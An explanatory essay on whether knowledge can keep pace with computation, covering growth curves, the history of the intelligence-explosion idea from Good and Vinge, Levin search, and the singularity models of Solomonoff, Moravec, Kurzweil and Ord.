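# Can the growth of knowledge keep pace with computation? Exponential progress and the intelligence explosion

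## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines improving their successors. The idea rests on a simpler claim, that knowledge should grow faster as computers speed up. The reasoning is that research is information processing, in which a researcher uses observations and earlier results to produce new results. A computer that can do this work should therefore do more of it in a day when it runs faster. Some of the new knowledge will be about how to build computers, which should make the next computers faster still.

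Such a loop might produce steady growth, explosive growth, or growth that slowly fades. Three quantities help distinguish these cases. Knowledge, W, is the stock of usable results that research has produced. Computing speed, V, is the number of operations that all computers doing research carry out per unit of time. Cumulative computation, C, is the total number of operations performed for research so far, which is V added up over time.

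If V stays constant, C grows by the same amount each year. If V doubles every year, C soon doubles every year too, because computers perform about as many operations each year as in all earlier years together. For example, four years of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units total 15, and the fifth year adds 16. The simplest version of the claim is that each operation adds, on average, the same small amount to W. Knowledge then grows by the same amount every year if computing speed is constant, and by twice as much each year as the year before if speed doubles annually.

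W is harder to measure than computing power. Engineers can count operations, but nobody has an agreed unit of knowledge, and the choice of unit changes the shape of the curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) limited W to knowledge about designing and building computers, and let computing power rise in proportion to it. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) chose a unit such that each additional unit of W multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If computers double in speed every two years, the knowledge behind them grows exponentially by Kurzweil's measure but linearly by Moravec's. A claim about how fast W grows therefore means little until its author explains what one more unit of W does.

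Knowledge also improves computing in several ways. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. It expects automation to reach software first, where the only delay is the time needed to train new models, and chip production last, where somebody has to build factories. Only the two kinds of chip improvement raise V in the sense of operations per second. A better sorting algorithm, one of Moravec's examples, gets more out of each operation without increasing the number per second.

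### Four kinds of growth

People often call any fast growth "exponential", which hides the differences that matter here. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1, where t is the number of periods that have passed.

| Kind of growth | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential, 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
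| Double-exponential, 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic, 5/(5 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, here 100%, so the doubling time is constant. In double-exponential growth the exponent grows exponentially, and the gain per period climbs from 100% to 300%, then 1,500%, then 25,500%. The hyperbolic row grows slowest at first, with gains of 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. It takes four periods to catch up with the linear row, and one period later it has no finite value.

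The doubling times explain why. The hyperbolic quantity doubles whenever the time left until period 5 halves. Its first doubling takes 2.5 periods, the next 1.25, the next 0.625, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 5 periods. This produces a finite-time singularity, a definite date in the model before which the quantity passes every finite level. Doubling times in the double-exponential row also shrink, from 1 period to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the quantity stays finite on every date. Both rows count as superexponential because their percentage rate of growth keeps rising.

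Growth is exponential when the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity, and hyperbolic in the table's sense when the rate is proportional to the square of the quantity. The last row follows dx/dt = x²/5. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved a family of equations that includes this one, apart from the choice of time unit.

Whether a curve has a finite-time singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows in practice. If each period is a year, the hyperbolic row overtakes the double-exponential one only in the last tenth of a second before its singularity, when both are above two billion. The singularity can also be hard to foresee. Moravec remarked that an observer might for a time mistake his own singular curve for an exponential.

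No one needs to believe in the infinite value either. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as limits of the theory. He thinks a singularity in a growth model probably marks a change to another kind of growth, or a point where factors outside the model take over. He found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. Nothing physical reaches infinity, but that objection doesn't apply to what the model predicts for the years before the singularity.

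### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered this subject through *John von Neumann*, a memoir by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He paraphrases the conversation in one sentence and mentions neither computers nor a mechanism that would bring the singularity about. In the previous sentence, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity may lose interest in abstract science. The passage is weak evidence that von Neumann believed in an intelligence explosion.

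The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His 1962 paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the stages. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense one with that of a baby, and for a little more one with that of the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Science then develops explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science had developed before. That definition is compatible with every row of the table except perhaps the first. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine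 intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

The best-known version came three years later, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Both of his dates passed without such a machine, which counts against his timing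 but doesn't test the argument, because the argument only describes what happens once the machine exists.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the central step more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans design a machine more intelligent than any human, it will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any machine humans can design. That means it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

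Good's argument establishes that each machine will be better than the last, but not how much better or how long each improvement will take. For example, if the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, every generation beats the one before, yet none is ever more than 22% better than the first. The disagreement about an explosion is mostly about the size of each step and the time it takes.

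Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones in less and less calendar time. He credits this idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Either explosion could happen without the other. The claim about W and V is closer to the speed explosion, because V counts operations regardless of how clever they are.

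Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer at San Diego State University, saw the difficulty in this. Chalmers credits him with introducing the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge developed the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. There he called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, more operations per second are not enough to produce every kind of knowledge. The simple claim that W rises with C holds only if researchers could already make the discoveries in question, given time.

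Vinge's positive case is an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test variations in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would differ as much from the human past as humans differ from the lower animals. The analogy applies only to problems that researchers can simulate instead of testing solutions in the real world.

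He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in 2026. If he was wrong, he expected that designers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of their own work and that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful computers but be unable to improve them further, which in the terms used above means that V would stop responding to W.

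Vinge's influential essay contains no equations. He wrote of "an exponential runaway", although a strict exponential grows at a constant relative rate. Sandberg notes that one could formalise the story as an exponential process in which new technology shortens the doubling time. The exact function would then determine whether growth reaches a singularity in finite time or only accelerates.

### Three meanings of "the singularity"

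By the 2000s, the word "singularity" stood for several theses. In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change, the view he associates with Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change the future will bring. Its strong form holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore date the arrival of new technologies fairly precisely. The event horizon is Vinge's thesis that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything people have known. Its strong form holds that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody could know where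 the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue. The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop, and its strong form adds that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts the other two schools. One holds that such machines would speed up research, which should bend the trend upwards. The other holds that nobody can predict what the machines would do, so nobody should be able to draw the trend past their arrival.

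The strong horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner, and a forecaster might similarly predict something about the pace of research without foreseeing its results. Unpredictability is also different from speed, since hyperbolic growth is predictable up to the date when the curve goes to infinity, and a slow change may lead somewhere that nobody foresaw.

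Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity". One is an inflexion point at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Chalmers reserves the term for Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything grows to infinity. Clearer names are "intelligence explosion" for that mechanism and "finite-time singularity" for the property of an equation whose solution reaches infinity in finite time.

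People often confuse two questions. The first is whether knowledge can keep growing exponentially as computation grows, or will grow faster or slower than that. The second is whether people living through such growth would notice a break. Vinge allowed for more than one answer to the second question. In 1993 he imagined the old rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye". In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described both this kind of "hard takeoff" and a "soft" one that would take years, perhaps with a debatable beginning and end.

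Answering one question does not settle the other. The exponential row of the table has no special date, but in its fifth period it gains 16, as much as the total it had reached by then. People who judge change by amounts might well call that period a revolution. Its growth rate is still 100%, as in every earlier period, so people who judge change by percentages would find nothing unusual in it.

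## Why would knowledge grow in step with computation?

The case for expecting knowledge (W) to keep pace with cumulative computation (C) has four premises:

1. Research is information processing, so computers can do all of it.
2. The computers work in a setting where extra computation turns into extra research.
3. Results accumulate, so later work can build on them.
4. The next result costs about as many operations as the last one did.

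If all four hold, doubling C doubles W. The first three establish only that more computation brings more knowledge. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which determines the shape of the curve.

### What a rational environment assumes

"Rational environment" is a working label for the setting in the second premise, not an established term. It covers four assumptions:

- **Scarce computation.** Researchers have enough data, equipment and ideas to keep every computer busy, so computation is what limits them.
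- **Good allocation.** They spend it on the most promising work.
- **Sharing.** They pass on their results, so nobody has to find the same thing twice.
- **A learnable world.** It has regularities, and what researchers learn from one problem helps with others.

The clearest version of such a setting comes from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, whose *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) assumes a virtual society of interacting, rational software agents intelligent enough to construct a more intelligent next generation. He suggests picturing an online world like Second Life, populated at first by copies of human minds. He also assumes that a computer could in principle simulate everything in nature, including the human mind, which supplies the first premise.

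Hutter argues that computation will be scarce. Agents that try to acquire computing resources will tend to displace those that don't, so the society will soon use up whatever amount exists. If that amount is fixed, he expects inventions, fashions and art to continue but finds an intelligence explosion implausible, even with better algorithms.

However, his society does not guarantee that agents will share their discoveries, so rational agents alone do not make an environment rational. The agents compete, and they limit their hostility only as far as this serves their own interests. An agent may gain by keeping a discovery secret, or by using its computation to outdo a rival instead of for research.

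Good allocation has an exact meaning in simple cases. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), written in the mid-1980s by Ray Solomonoff, whom Chalmers credits with the idea of a speed explosion, describes one. A gambling house offers many bets with the same prize but different odds and prices. A gambler who always takes the bet with the highest chance of winning per dollar spends the least, on average, before winning. The same rule works for time, with days in place of dollars. Suppose one line of research takes ten days and has a 50% chance of success, while another takes one day and has a 20% chance. Trying the short one first, and the long one only if it fails, takes 9 days on average, while the reverse order takes 10.5.

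Real researchers don't know their odds of success, and some discoveries are worth more than others, so they may allocate computation poorly. But this changes the shape of the curve only if their allocation gets worse as C grows. If they always waste nine-tenths of their computation, they have a tenth of the knowledge they could have had, but their knowledge still doubles whenever C doubles.

### Four relations between knowledge and computation

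To compare the possible curves, let W count results of roughly equal importance. The letters a, b and k stand for positive constants.

| Relation | Formula | Mechanism | Cost of the next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | W = aC | Many separate problems of equal difficulty | Stays constant |
| Power law | W = aC^b, with b below 1 | Some effort duplicates other effort, increasingly so at larger scale | Rises as a power of W |
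| Logarithmic | W = a log C | Blind search for longer and longer solutions | Rises by a fixed percentage with every result |
| Exponential | W = ae^(kC) | Each result makes all later research cheaper | Falls in proportion to 1/W |

The proportional case describes work such as simulating a million chemical compounds one after another, where the last compound takes as much computation as the first. Duplicated work can turn this proportional relationship into a power law, but only if the duplicated share keeps growing. For example, if quadrupling the computation only doubles the number of distinct results, W grows as the square root of C.

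The proportional case also depends heavily on the assumption that problems are equally difficult. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many dissimilar problems. Suppose, for example, that a field has ten problems that need between 1 and 10 units of computation, ten that need between 10 and 100, ten that need between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Researchers who solve the easiest ones first get ten more results each time their total computation grows about tenfold. W then grows only as the logarithm of C, even though no one duplicates work or searches blindly.

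The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar law in 1978. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher inferred a logarithmic relationship after observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Academia Europaea's *Nicholas Rescher* states his principle as knowledge in a field growing only with the logarithm of the volume of information. Wagner-Döbler, in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found that data on 19th-century mathematics and physics fit the law except in each discipline's early phase, when a square root fit better. He compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors, which is a rough proxy for knowledge and doesn't include computation. Economists have since estimated the returns to research more directly.

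### Why blind search gives a logarithm

The purest case of logarithmic growth is a search that starts with no knowledge of where the answer is. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described such a method, now known as Levin search or universal search. If a problem has a solution that a computer can check, the method will find one by searching through all possible programs, in an efficient order, for a program that produces it.

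The method gives each n-bit program the probability 2^(−n), the chance of producing its exact string of bits by tossing a coin n times. As Solomonoff describes in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, the searcher picks a small time limit T and runs each program for at most T times its probability, so short programs get more time than long ones. If none of them solves the problem, the searcher doubles T and starts again. The time limit also stops programs that would otherwise run forever.

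According to Solomonoff, if the successful program has probability p and takes time t to run and check, the whole search takes at most 2t/p. One extra bit in the program halves p, so it doubles the maximum search time. With t at a millionth of a second, a 40-bit solution takes up to 25 days to find, a 41-bit solution up to 51 days, and a 50-bit solution up to 71 years. If each new problem in a field requires a program one bit longer than the last, every doubling of C brings exactly one more result, so W grows as the logarithm of C.

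Levin search is nonetheless close to the best possible method for a searcher who knows nothing in advance. If the best specialised program for a task is n bits long, Levin search takes at most about 2^n times as long as that program (Achille and Soatto, 2025, *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*). This factor does not grow with the size of the individual problem, but it can be enormous. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) gives the example of a solution that is 400 bits (50 bytes) long. Finding it would take on the order of 2^400 times as long as running it, or more than 10^120 times, and no realistic increase in computing speed would make up for that.

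### How solved problems shorten the search

Solomonoff replied that a researcher needs to search blindly only once. After solving a problem, the machine revises its probabilities so that programs resembling the successful one become more likely. It also assigns short codes to sequences of instructions that have proved useful, which makes later solutions containing them shorter and therefore easier to find.

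Solomonoff proposed spending about as much time on this revision as on solving the problem itself. The machine looks for a shorter joint description of everything it has learned, so it has to find what the solutions have in common. Solomonoff compared this to the history of astronomy. Kepler's laws condensed Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets, and Newton could find his own laws much more easily from Kepler's than from the raw data.

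The gain can be very large, because shortening a program reduces the search time exponentially. In Solomonoff's worked example, a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^(−16), so finding it takes about 10^10 seconds, or 317 years. If earlier experience allows the machine to describe the solution in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10^(−8) and the same computer finds it in 100 seconds, a hundred million times faster. Solomonoff guessed from the performance of text-compression programs that experience could shorten programs by a factor of two or perhaps three.

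Small experiments confirm that learning from earlier solutions can speed up later searches. Özkural had a program work out six simple functions from examples. It took 7,150 seconds without learning from earlier solutions and 245 seconds with it, about 29 times faster. To find the fourth power of a number, the program applied its earlier squaring function twice, and the search was 272 times faster. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2002) reports that his program solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, about a thousand times faster after first solving a simpler task with a similar recursive structure.

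These were toy problems, and people had chosen them so that each would help with the next. Solomonoff called the design of such training sequences a crucial and challenging problem. Each step must be small enough for the machine to manage, and he expected that people would not always know how to break a large step into smaller ones. At the frontier of research, nobody has arranged the problems in order of difficulty. Faster computers help somewhat, since, as Solomonoff points out in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, they allow larger "conceptual jumps" between problems. But with Levin search, a computer a thousand times faster can cover a gap only ten bits wider.

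Achille and Soatto prove a general version of Solomonoff's idea. Past data can speed up the search for a solution by a factor of up to 2^m, where m is the number of bits of information the data and the solution share. Ten shared bits can make the search about a thousand times faster, and twenty about a million times faster.

Counting bits also shows how the four relations are connected. Suppose that after using everything already known, a researcher still has to guess n bits to find the next result, so that it takes about 2^n trials. What matters is how n changes as W grows:

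- If n stays the same, every result costs the same, and W is proportional to C.
- If n rises by one whenever W doubles, the cost of a result is proportional to W. The total cost is then proportional to W², so W grows as the square root of C.
- If n rises by one with every new result, costs double each time, and W grows as the logarithm of C.
- If n falls by one whenever W doubles, each result costs half as much as it did when W was half as large, and W grows exponentially with C.

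Under these assumptions, the exponential relation cannot last, because n cannot fall below zero. Even a researcher whose first guess is always right has to use some computation to check it. Once n reaches zero, W grows only in proportion to C, unless checking also starts to take less computation.

Solomonoff's reply therefore refutes the claim that search must limit knowledge to growing as the logarithm of computation, but it does not show that knowledge grows in proportion to computation. That would happen only if accumulated knowledge kept the number of missing bits constant as problems got harder. The mathematics does not guarantee this, so whether it happens is an empirical question.

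### When computation grows fivefold a year

Suppose, for illustration, that C grows fivefold every year. W starts at 1 in every row of the table. In the logarithmic row, W increases by one unit each time C doubles, and in the exponential row, W doubles each time C increases by one unit.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| W, proportional | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
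| W, square root | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 11.2 | 25 |
| W, logarithmic | 1 | 3.32 | 5.64 | 7.97 | 10.3 |
| W, exponential | 1 | 16 | 17 million | 2 × 10^37 | 7 × 10^187 |

If computation grows fivefold a year, knowledge proportional to it also grows fivefold, and knowledge proportional to its square root grows about 2.24-fold. Both are exponential, because the growth factor is the same every year. The square root only lengthens the doubling time from about five months to a little over ten. Under any power law W = C^b, knowledge also grows exponentially, by a factor of 5^b a year. Even an exponent of 0.1 gives steady growth of 17% a year.

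Under the logarithm, W gains the same 2.32 units every year. It is ahead of the square root for the first two years, but its percentage growth falls from 232% in the first year to 29% in the fourth and continues towards zero. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially over time under any power law but not under a logarithm, unless C grows double-exponentially.

The exponential row has the opposite problem. It passes 10^187 in the fourth year, so it is hard to believe that it describes any lasting process.

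This conclusion depends on what W counts, and Moravec and Kurzweil used different units. Cotton-Barratt considers breakthroughs whose effects multiply, so if each of two breakthroughs would halve the cost of a product, both together cut it to a quarter. Suppose every doubling of C brings one breakthrough and every breakthrough makes computers 25% more efficient. The number of breakthroughs then grows as the logarithm of C, but efficiency grows as C to the power of about 0.32. If C grows fivefold a year, efficiency rises by 68% a year, while the number of breakthroughs rises by 2.32 each year. Efficiency matters more than the number of breakthroughs for the loop between knowledge and computers.

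### Which premise each objection attacks

The objection that problems become increasingly difficult, which includes Rescher's law, challenges the premise that the next result takes as much computation as the last. Other objections challenge the assumptions about the rational environment or the accumulation of results.

Özkural argues against the assumption that researchers share their results. He treats civilisation as one large search for solutions to technological problems. Researchers who don't share their results repeat each other's work, and he sees simultaneous independent inventions as a sign of this. In Levin search, a thousand computers that divide the list of programs between them can find a solution nearly a thousand times faster than one computer, but if they all work through the same list in the same order without communicating, they find it no sooner than one would. Secrecy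 also prevents researchers from using earlier solutions to shorten their own searches.

Özkural concludes that strict intellectual property laws would become a serious bottleneck as problems get harder. He recommends free software licences and patent reform, with shorter protection if technology speeds up. He doesn't estimate how much research is currently wasted because of secrecy or weigh that loss against the research that patents encourage. As with poor allocation, a constant share of waste would slow growth without changing the shape of the curve. The objection is more serious if competition intensifies as the stakes rise, since the wasted share would then grow.

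Sharing knowledge may be technically easier for machines than for people. Solomonoff noted that merging the probabilities several machines have learned from different problems can produce a machine more capable than any of them. But he added that simple merging does not combine the machines' methods into new ones.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Zeki Doruk Erden (2025) disputes the premise that results accumulate, arguing that today's neural networks lose what they have learned when they are trained on something new. Training adjusts a network to fit the new examples without protecting its performance on the old ones. Developers can prevent the loss by mixing old examples into the new training data, but Erden considers this a workaround that becomes impractical as the number of old examples grows.

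How much computation retraining takes depends on how often it happens. If the system retrains on everything it knows after each new result, the thousandth result takes a thousand times as much computation as the first, and W grows as the square root of C. If it retrains only when its stock of results has doubled, successive rounds take 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of computation. Together they take less than twice as much as the last round, so W can stay proportional to C. Between rounds, the system can look up recent results in written form, as human researchers do. Erden's objection therefore lowers the expected rate of growth but does not rule out exponential growth.

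Plenty of computation can also keep knowledge from accumulating. Achille and Soatto show that a system under no time pressure can use brute force to solve any problem whose solution can be checked, without learning anything that makes the next problem easier. Solomonoff's reply works only for systems that have a reason to save time.

The growth of knowledge may also be limited by a lack of information rather than computation. Hutter imagines speeding up an agent while its surroundings stay the same. The agent has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information. He also expects that agents confined to a virtual world would find it hard or impossible to discover new physics. Progress would then also depend on how quickly experiments can be done. Achille and Soatto avoid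 this difficulty by studying only problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as theorems with a proof checker or software with a set of tests. They acknowledge that most real problems also require learning from data.

Achille and Soatto's work also reveals a weakness in the assumption of a learnable world, which is that a very simple world would limit how much learning can help. They prove that experience can speed up problem-solving by a factor of at most 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process behind the data and the problems. If that program were 30 bits long, experience could make research about a billion times faster, but no more. For experience to keep speeding up research, the world has to be regular enough that solving one problem helps with another, and complex enough that there is always more to learn. Achille and Soatto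 assume that it is, based on Hilberg's law, a conjecture that the information shared by two bodies of text keeps growing as they get longer. The law describes text that people have written, so it is only indirect evidence about nature.

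## When does the loop between knowledge and computers run away?

The fivefold yearly growth of computation in the last table came from outside the argument. The original idea was that new knowledge would itself speed up the computers. Two equations close this loop:

- V = F(W), where F is the rule that turns what researchers know into computing speed
- dW/dt = V, so that every operation adds the same amount to knowledge, as it does when W is proportional to C

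Together they give dW/dt = F(W). The growth of knowledge then depends only on F, which describes how much faster computers become when researchers learn a little more. The loop runs away if growth is superexponential, whether or not it reaches a finite-time singularity.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote equations for such a loop in computer science. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity. It concerns the period after a machine can match a human researcher in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first such machine is expensive, but its owners can copy its memory into others. The size of the research community then depends on money and the price of hardware. Solomonoff used three quantities:

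- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start.
- R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R = 1, one year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.

He connected them as follows:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The community grows each year by the machines that the budget buys, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a proportionally higher rate. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large halves it every two years. Eliminating x leaves one equation:

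dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The rate of growth depends on the square of c, so for any positive R the community becomes infinite at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He calculated that this would take 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Integrating his equation gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too high. Cutting the budget R from 1 to 0.01 makes the time to the infinity point less than five times as long.

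With R = 0.1, the community is twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8, a hundred times after 10.9, and infinite after 11.0.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Earlier price drops had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

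He therefore predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. Even this would require the hardware industry to increase computing power per dollar another hundredfold in about a year, as the community grows from ten to a hundred times its original size. At the old rate, with prices halving every four years, that would take 27 years.

To attach dates to the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

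In an afterthought, he conceded that his estimate of the hardware cost might be three to ten times too low. But he thought another error might cancel this out. Matching the community might take far less hardware than he had assumed, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas much more fully than separate scientists can.

### Moravec's cases

In 1999 Moravec left money out of the loop. He measured knowledge, W, so that each additional unit multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor, which gives V = exp(W). He first considered people doing all the research at a steady pace, then computers doing it alone, and then both together. He also tried weaker links between W and V. The table gives the main cases, with units chosen to remove the constants.

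| Who does research | Rate of new knowledge | Computing speed | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | dW/dt = 1 | V = exp(W) | W = t, V = exp(t) | V grows exponentially |
| Computers | dW/dt = V | V = exp(W) | W = log(−1/t), V = −1/t | Singularity at t = 0 |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = exp(W) | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) | Singularity at t = 0 |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = W | W = exp(t) − 1 | W grows exponentially |
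| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = W² | W = tan t | Singularity at t = π/2 |

When people do all the research, computing power doubles regularly, as in Moore's law. Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working while computers gradually overtook them. If computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, V = exp(W), progress from this combined research looks like Moore's law for a long time, because the computers contribute almost nothing at first.

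In its solution, the singularity comes exactly one doubling time, at the old rate, after computers begin to contribute as much as people. If computing power used to double every two years, computers contribute 1% as much as people about 13 years before the singularity, 10% as much seven years before it, and an equal amount two years before it. They reach ten times as much only three and a half months before it.

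With Solomonoff's four-year doubling time, Moravec's equations reach the singularity four years after machines match people, while Solomonoff's own equations take 5.7 years if R = 0.1. Moravec assumes that new knowledge speeds up all computing at once, whereas Solomonoff assumes that researchers keep their old machines and have to buy new ones.

Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations, such as a better algorithm, a simpler processor design and a more compact circuit, each of which multiplies the effect of the others. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation.

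He therefore weakened the link to V = exp(√W) and then to V = exp(W^(1/4)), but the singularity remained. It disappeared with V = W but, contrary to his expectation, returned with V = W². That relation would hold if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

His 2003 note, which replaced the earlier one, starts from a simpler equation. Moravec wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

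dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1 and a singularity at t = 1, while an exponent of 1.01 means n = 100 and delays the singularity to t = 100. As the exponent gets closer to 1, the singularity moves arbitrarily far into the future and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential.

A distant singularity matters little in practice. With an exponent of 1.01, x has passed 10^30 by t = 50, halfway to the singularity. Physical limits would probably stop the process long before it reached the singularity.

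### Kurzweil's rising growth rate

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from Moravec's case, in which the loop does not run away. The computing power a dollar buys is proportional to knowledge, W, and new knowledge appears in proportion to computing power, so W grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding to it.

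He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well. If spending grows at rate g and k is a constant, the equation and its solution are

dW/dt = k exp(gt) W

W = W₀ exp((k/g)(exp(gt) − 1))

In this case knowledge grows double-exponentially, because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to spending. Suppose W starts growing at 10% a year and spending doubles every ten years. The growth rate is 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty, but W remains finite at every date.

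As evidence, Kurzweil says that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by 2005. These figures support a rising growth rate, but not specifically a double exponential. In a double exponential of this kind, the doubling time shrinks by roughly equal percentages in equal periods. In Moravec's singular solution, it shrinks by nearly equal amounts, which fits doubling times of three, two and one years at least as well.

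Sandberg asks why spending on computers should grow at a fixed rate regardless of what researchers discover. Kurzweil's appendix makes the question harder to avoid, because it attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology. Sandberg suggests that the equations would have a singularity if knowledge enriched the economy and thereby raised spending on computers. This goes slightly too far, because if spending rose only with the logarithm of W, knowledge would still grow double-exponentially without a singularity.

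### A test for singularities

A single test covers all loops of the form dW/dt = F(W). Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it by adding up time. When knowledge stands at W it grows at the rate F(W), so a small gain dW takes a time of dW/F(W). The time needed to climb from the starting level W₀ to infinity is therefore

T = ∫ dW/F(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

If F stays positive however large W grows and the integral converges to a finite value, there is a singularity at time T. If the integral diverges, W is finite at every date.

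When V = W², growth is hyperbolic and reaches a singularity because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When V = W log W, using natural logarithms and starting from W = 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, a series whose sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

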